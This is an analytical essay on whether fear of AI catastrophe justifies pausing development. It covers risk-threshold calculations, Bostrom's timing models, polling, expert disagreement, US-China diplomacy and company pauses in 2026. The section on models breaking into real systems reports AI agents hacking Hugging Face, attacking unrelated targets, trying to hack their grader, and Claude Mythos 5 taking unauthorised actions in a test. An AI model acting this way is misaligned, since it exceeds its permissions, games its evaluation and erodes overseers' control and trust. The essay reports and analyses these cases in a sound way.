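A pause gives up only part of the benefit, so a much smaller risk can justify it than would justify giving up all of it. The figures below are a new calculation based on the simplified example with a tenfold gain. They count each year as worth 2 percent less than the year before, the rate in Jones's main case. Each figure is the risk of going ahead at once above which a pause is worthwhile, assuming the pause would remove the danger completely.

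| Risk aversion | Two-year pause | Ten-year pause | Giving up AI for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.1% | 5.0% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 7.6% |

Someone unwilling to give up AI over a 5 percent risk of extinction could therefore still want to wait ten years. With risk aversion of 2, the extinction risk needed to justify a ten-year pause rises from 2.4 to 6.3 percent if AI would also double life expectancy, because some people would die during the pause.

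But if people are no better at controlling AI after a ten-year pause than before it, they have only postponed the same gamble. Supporters of a pause therefore have to show both that AI is dangerous and that the extra time would make it safer.

Spending money might also reduce the risk. The Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* summarises a talk in which Jones asked whether society is massively underinvesting in reducing AI's possible harms. On his figures, a person who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, or two and a half years' consumption, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. In a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, he noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the cases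 he modelled, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the danger from AI, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider AI that can outdo humans at all economically valuable work, with outcomes ranging from human extinction to an end to scarcity. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They similarly find that even a low probability of extinction justifies very large spending on safety, and that in some cases a person would prefer that nobody developed such AI at all.

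A government that pays for safety research gives up some money but need not fall behind its rivals. Fear should therefore lead to spending more easily than to a pause. Nobody knows how much research it will take to make a superintelligence safe, so it is harder to say how much the spending would help.

### Why the people in charge may see it differently

Jones's calculation suggests that rich people should be the most cautious. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average should refuse a 2 percent risk of extinction even if taking it would make them ten times richer still, while someone who consumes half the average should accept a risk of up to 26 percent. The same reasoning suggests that poorer countries have more reason to gamble on AI than rich ones, if they would share in the gains.

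Yet some of the richest people in the world are paying for the AI race. They may put a low value on caution, or think that the risk is tiny. They may also want things besides wealth, such as fame, power or a place in history. But an investor could share all of Jones's assumptions and still put money into AI, because one investor pulling out would hardly change the danger. The acceptable risks above apply only to someone who can decide whether the world gets AI.

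Investors also lose more from delay than the public does. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, power and chips between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of the economy than America spent on its railways. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, according to Furman. A two-year pause that barely affected national income could still ruin a firm that had borrowed heavily to build data centres and expected revenue from a new model to pay for them.

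Political leaders' short horizons can favor restraint or discourage it. On Furman's forecast, AI would make the economy only about 4 percent larger by the end of a four-year term, so a leader would give up little by waiting. If AI brought 10 percent annual growth, the difference would be 38 percent, which a politician would be very reluctant to give up. The danger may also lie beyond the next election. A president who expects a disaster in ten years, if at all, would get no credit for preventing it but would take a lot of blame if share prices fell this year.

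### The case for hurrying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make people worry about losing control of AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he has also made the most detailed case that delay would be deadly. About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without an operation but may also die from it.

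In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that went well would cure ageing, leaving everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if

**(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40**

which holds for any risk of extinction below 97 percent. Few people would accept such a gamble, and the formula ignores some obvious reasons to refuse. It treats a thousand extra years as fifty times as good as twenty, and it counts a small chance of an immensely long life as full compensation for almost certain death. Bostrom's more complicated models allow for people who care less about distant years, and they favour more caution.

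He also considers waiting, which makes AI safer each year, but about 2.5 percent of people die during each year of delay. According to his formula, if safety work cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth each year, people should launch a superintelligence once that risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of work would lower the risk by roughly 2 percentage points, which would not outweigh the deaths during that year. This means waiting a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent, but only eight months if it starts at 20 percent.

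These answers depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, then by the same formula they should wait until the risk fell to about 6 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that would take nearly eleven years instead of eight months. The case for hurrying therefore depends mostly on curing ageing, and it is much weaker for anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could do that within their lifetime.

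The case for accepting risk is also stronger for some people than for others. Suppose again that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with eight years left would live longer on average by accepting any risk of catastrophe below 71 percent. For a child with 70 years left, the limit is 22 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. He notes that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but that young people may likewise want it sooner for their parents' sake.

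Bostrom is open to a pause late in development, because he thinks safety research will go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. He thinks a few months or years then would be worth more than the same time now, so his advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a country that had raced to build the system might find it very hard to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing weakens the ability to hold back, and that tests are of little use to a developer who can't act on a bad result. They add that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

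### People who are not yet born

In his paper, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and including them can reverse the paper's conclusion. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, counting future lives, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made human survival more likely.

If humanity could otherwise last for another million years, delaying superintelligence by ten years would take up one part in 100,000 of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points, even if superintelligence would make every later year much better. About 600 million people would die in those ten years, which is a terrible loss, but on this view they are few compared with all the people who might live later.

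Jones found that concern for the future does not always favour caution. If the choice is between infinite wealth now and never having AI, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give distant years more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too. That result assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever, whereas future generations could also have those longer lives if AI arrived after a pause.

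Governments rarely give much weight to people a million years from now, and often give little to foreigners alive today, but they do care about voters' children. A parent who wants a child to grow up has a reason to fear extinction, whatever they think about the distant future. So does a grandparent, even one who would personally gain from faster AI development.

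## Who fears AI catastrophe, and do rivals fear the same thing?

Parents and grandparents can slow AI development only if they fear extinction and their governments listen to them. In September 2026, after a series of warnings from inside the industry, most Americans told pollsters they were worried, but how many said so depended heavily on the question. The table compares results from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a Politico survey described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

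| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Adults nationwide | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

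The same person could give all three answers or only the last, because people can worry about a disaster without expecting it. September's warnings may explain some of the difference, but people were worried before then. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that the figure was 64 percent of 2,140 adults in late September.

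Few people vote on this worry. Only 6 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. Among the 27 percent who thought extinction likely, about 7 percent named it. Some of the others may not quite believe their own answer, or may think they can do nothing about it. In an interview for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the film *Terminator* and said he had no way to control what happens.

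Most Americans want AI development to slow or stop. Quinnipiac found that 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent), and the first fear gives less reason for restraint.

### When the question mentions China

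In polls, Americans mostly stay worried about AI even when reminded of the rivalry with China. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China, and a majority chose stricter rules (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14 percent said the reverse (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). About eight in ten of the adults in Ortutay and Sanders's report thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China.

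Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way. "Stricter rules" could also mean much less than a pause, and losing a lead sounds less serious than losing a war. In an earlier survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow China's progress. An older poll by America's New Majority Project suggests that framing affects the answers. Support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points when pollsters mentioned Chinese leadership in the question, although it still reached only 33 percent.

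Those who care most about the race are also closer to political power. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, as did 56 percent of people over 65 but only 26 percent of those under 30. Three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Stanford's AI Index, cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, puts American companies slightly ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that believes it is behind is less willing to pause, so this mistake could make it harder to win support for restraint.

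Voters are also split on whether the United States should work with other countries on AI. In May 2026, 51 percent of the 1,002 voters interviewed for Fox News (2026) wanted it to coordinate with them, while 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose one option and six in ten Republicans chose the other.

### The fear of missing the bus

Chinese people seem much less worried about AI than Americans. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026) reports that in a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of Chinese respondents but only 35 percent of Americans said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Opinion varies widely elsewhere too. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans.

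None of these questions was about extinction. A survey of students at elite Chinese universities, from about 2024, came closer. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that the students rated misaligned AI the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But they leaned towards thinking that AI would be developed safely only if China and the United States cooperated. Elite students are a small and unusual group, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey.

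There are two reasons to be careful with the Chinese figures. The Star notes that censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, so pessimists may be keeping quiet. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that much of the apparent enthusiasm is fear of being left behind. More than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999 while people in the booming south grew rich, and many Chinese people concluded that anyone who misses the next big change will get no second chance. Someone who pays for an AI course because they are terrified of becoming obsolete may tell a pollster that AI is beneficial.

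If Asterisk is right, the Chinese public is more anxious about AI than polls suggest, but this anxiety makes people want more AI and expect to lose more through restraint. Officials have long applied the same reasoning to the whole country, with the saying that those who fall behind get beaten.

### Experts who cannot agree on the odds

Experts disagree even more than the public. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5 percent for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. It was 10 percent in a different group, who were asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced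 AI. The second event is included in the first and can't be more likely, so these numbers are rough impressions. Skill at building AI systems also doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects on society.

A smaller, newer survey suggests that some researchers have never considered the main argument for worrying. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the argument that an AI with almost any aim would resist being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

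The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring the two sides together. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, gave 0.38 percent. Months of exchanging arguments did not close the gap. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's was still about 20 percent.

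Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for evidence that might change people's minds by 2030. The best candidate was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Yet over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how easily society would adapt to it. The debate took place in 2023, and anyone who was sceptical because they thought there was plenty of time should be worried by how fast AI has progressed since.

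A government's policy could depend on which group advises it. Suppose racing speeds up a country's progress by as much as Roussel and colleagues assume, and its rival is equally capable. A government that put the risk from racing at 20 percent would keep a mutual pause if it thought disaster was about as bad as winning is good. If it put the risk at 0.12 percent, it would have to think disaster was about 320 times as bad as winning is good.

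In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he also judged current models low-risk. Hubinger sees more of these systems than most people do, but people who already fear loss of control are more likely to take jobs preventing it. Ministers can easily find other informed people who disagree with him.

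### What Washington says it fears

President Donald Trump talks mostly about losing the lead in AI. He has said that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in the technology. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, an Associated Press story of 17 September 2026 carried by ABC News, reports that he has said the country that leads in AI "wins" and has argued that more regulation could let China overtake America. He has dismissed warnings that AI could end humanity.

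Companies have encouraged this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat while pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts. The threat may still be real, but well-funded people with a financial interest keep reminding officials of it.

The administration's second fear is misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses, and that it would not release the model publicly. A month later, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on keeping such models away from "nonstate actors". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that China's foreign ministry confirmed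 plans for a dialogue. The United States could act on both Bessent's fear and Trump's without slowing AI development.

### What Beijing says it fears

Xi has spoken about loss of control more directly than Trump. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, quotes the speech. MIRI, a non-profit that wants a halt to superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo leaves out contrary evidence. DW reports that at the same event Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", a remark plainly aimed at the United States.

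Chinese technical advisers have gone into more detail. The country's leading AI standards body published a second version of its safety framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpret it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

But "loss of control" can mean several things in Chinese documents. In a passage quoted in Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics*, the framework warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists might then acquire. This is a fear of misuse. The Star reports that Beijing also worries about AI weakening the Communist Party's grip on power. An American negotiator who hears the phrase should therefore ask who would lose control of what.

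Beijing also fears American efforts to hold China back. In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, but also for the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Chinese officials saw a warning about a shared disaster paired with a plan to keep their country behind. Even among Americans, 26 percent told Politico's pollsters that AI leaders' warnings of human extinction were marketing.

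Mythos produced a similar reaction. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or an excuse to deny them access. Once they believed the model was powerful, they worried that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. The model therefore alarmed both Washington and Beijing, but Beijing was alarmed partly because it had no equivalent.

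### Two frightened governments can still race

A danger can be widely feared without giving rivals a shared reason for restraint. In the two-state example from the start, each state loses 1,000 in a disaster and 50 if its rival is stronger. A state should then hold back only if it is at least 69 percent sure that its rival will too. The table shows how that threshold changes with the fear of disaster and the fear of a stronger rival.

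| Loss in a disaster | Rival's advantage costs 50 | Rival's advantage costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 93% |
| 2,000 | 33% | 79% |

A state that becomes twice as afraid of disaster needs 33 percent trust instead of 69 percent. But if it also becomes ten times as afraid of its rival, it needs 79 percent. News that AI is extremely powerful tends to increase both fears, as Mythos did in Beijing.

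The talks between the United States and China in Geneva in May 2024 suggest that each side cared more about its position against the other than about anything the other might do to make AI safer. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted. Washington would not lift the controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, and Singer thinks it should refuse again. The Americans may also have refused because they doubted that China would keep such promises, though that doubt also comes from fear of the rival.

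The same distrust appears in Congress, though not along party lines. Semafor asked three senators about the dialogue planned in 2026. James Lankford, a Republican, supported it, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to it. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal technology.

### Are the two sides' fears converging?

Singer is more hopeful about 2026 than about 2024, and he has some good evidence that recognition of the most extreme risks is, as he writes, "no longer one-sided". Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment describes this counterpart as part of a more concrete Chinese discussion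 of catastrophic risk. Several leading Chinese scientists have also warned publicly about superhuman AI.

Official language has changed too. In 2023, China's UN ambassador spoke of stopping AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", and China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Three years later, Xi himself gave the warning. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes a Reuters report that Beijing might restrict exports of Chinese models because of what hackers could do with them. Such restrictions would give up some of the influence China has gained by spreading its technology through free, downloadable models. But the United States had just imposed similar controls on Anthropic's models, so Beijing may have been copying a rival as much as responding to a danger.

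Fear of misuse could also lead to talks about loss of control, because some of the work overlaps. Testing whether a model will help make a biological weapon involves many of the same methods as testing whether it deceives its developers. Officials who meet regularly about misuse would also know whom to call about loss of control. Unofficial contacts have already gone further. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip that three American researchers made to China in the spring of 2026 specifically to discuss loss of control.

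Even cooperation against misuse has limits. The United States might want China to stop releasing its best models openly, but MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see that as a disguised attempt to make China less competitive. They recommend that the two governments take parallel steps without bargaining. Each would share what it knows about testing and safeguards, then do what it considers right for its own reasons. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which each country wanted anyway. This approach needs very little trust, but it excludes any restraint that a government would accept only if its rival did too.

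## Has fear of AI led anyone to give something up so far?

Before the summer of 2026, hardly any government or company had given anything up out of fear of AI. Since then, two leading companies have paused or delayed some training, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. How much of this counts as restraint depends on what each party would have done anyway. For example, a company that halts training because its models have started misbehaving may only be protecting its business.

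### Letters and declarations

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory stopped, and less than four months later Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

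Anthropic's chief executive still thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks and researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is serious, but it also suited companies that wanted to carry on.

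In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on research and to meet again. Several companies also agreed to let governments test their models, but none of these commitments limited what anyone could build.

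By October 2025 several companies had openly made superintelligence their goal, which prompted the Future of Life Institute to call for its prohibition. The call drew an unusually wide range of supporters, from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. But few of the best-known signatories ran a company that would have had to stop, so they gave up little by signing.

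### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In late July, Anthropic reported incidents of its own, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

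OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

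The companies lost time in a close race by pausing, but they also had selfish reasons to do it. Both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, which had taught the models to pursue a high score in ways their developers never intended. A company that kept using the same methods could expect more break-ins, along with lawsuits and nervous customers. The pauses therefore show that companies will stop for a while after an accident, which is easier than stopping because of a disaster that has not happened yet.

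More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to help create a way to slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry thought it had led directly to the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

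### September's alarm

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to go public, which is a larger personal sacrifice than signing a letter.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He was alarmed mainly because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

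His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which meant giving up some secrecy but did not require the company to slow down.

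Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that if companies slowed down together, they could use this time without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. Sam Altman and Musk both supported the idea, which did not commit either of them to act before the others.

The two governments were less welcoming. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, while Chinese state media saw a Cold War plan to hold China back.

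Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further than Amodei. That month they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Congress has not passed the bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on *recursive self-improvement* (AI building better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in early December.

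### A dialogue and an alert channel

Eleven days after Trump's "hoax" remark, he and Xi Jinping finished a summit in the United States at which they reached an agreement on AI. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and would create a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

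The American list was almost the same as the Chinese one, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still calls it AI. An American negotiator who talks about superintelligence may therefore mean any advanced AI, including systems that companies already sell.

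September's alarm can't fully explain this agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a dialogue on AI safety in May, according to *For Trump in China, a tonal shift yields few results* (2026). That was two months before the break-ins came to light and four months before Amodei's essay. The earlier alarm over Mythos and hackers may have mattered more. Still, the incidents could have made an alert channel seem more urgent, and Bessent focused on it in talks the weekend before the summit.

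Like the hotline of 1963, the channel limits nothing, but using it could put a government at a disadvantage, because reporting a dangerous incident also tells its rival something about what its models can do and how badly its developers control them. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify an alert. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

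Bessent described the plans in more detail in New York on 10 November. In prepared remarks quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

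Trump's own position was unclear. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

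The Shenzhen meeting may have produced slightly more than speeches. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. This is weak evidence because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator. "Minimum guardrails" could also mean anything from a shared safety test to a promise to keep talking. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due in November or, if so, what it achieved.

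The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before Trump and Xi met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled afterwards. The restrictions may slow China's progress, but they let American developers carry on. American chip makers sacrifice sales, but mainly because their government fears a rival.

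### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, the day OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on capability, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had already delayed its next model by moving the start of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, from November to January. The delay was "at least six weeks", according to the announcement quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on human intentions and values.

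Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This makes the delay the clearest case so far of an AI company giving up time because of a danger that had not yet materialised.

By Amodei's account, Anthropic gave up a good deal. He wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay is roughly a tenth to a quarter of that lead over China. A delayed model also earns nothing until it is ready, although customers can still buy Anthropic's existing models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

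Delaying one stage of training delays dangerous AI by much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, so its staff could keep working on better methods for this model and later ones.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, was more impressed by another promise in the essay. After training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much these waits would delay two milestones if developers applied them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

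| Wait before a new model can help improve its successors | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait like this can have a larger effect than a single late start because it recurs with every important new model. It also slows AI research, which helps explain why the second milestone is delayed more than the first. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic has described its 14-day wait as an experiment.

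Moving staff may have been a bigger sacrifice for the company than the late start. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. People who know how to train the most advanced models are scarce, and their usual work keeps a company ahead. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That could cost Anthropic revenue if it lasts.

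Some of this would make sense for a company that cared only about profit. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and customers want models that follow instructions. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and been planning to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought faking a pause would be foolish because an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders can't easily settle this without seeing Anthropic's original schedule, so it would be useful to have evaluators with access to it.

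Investors did not treat the delay as a large loss, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have liked the promise of safer models, or thought six weeks too short to matter. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that it had found a way to break encryption. One morning's trading cannot show what the delay cost, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

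### Raising money while calling for restraint

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. Amodei said it was only a start.

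OpenAI presented several new products that same day, including a more independent personal assistant. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Delaying the public offering could protect OpenAI from shareholder pressure, but with that much private money it would not need to build any less.

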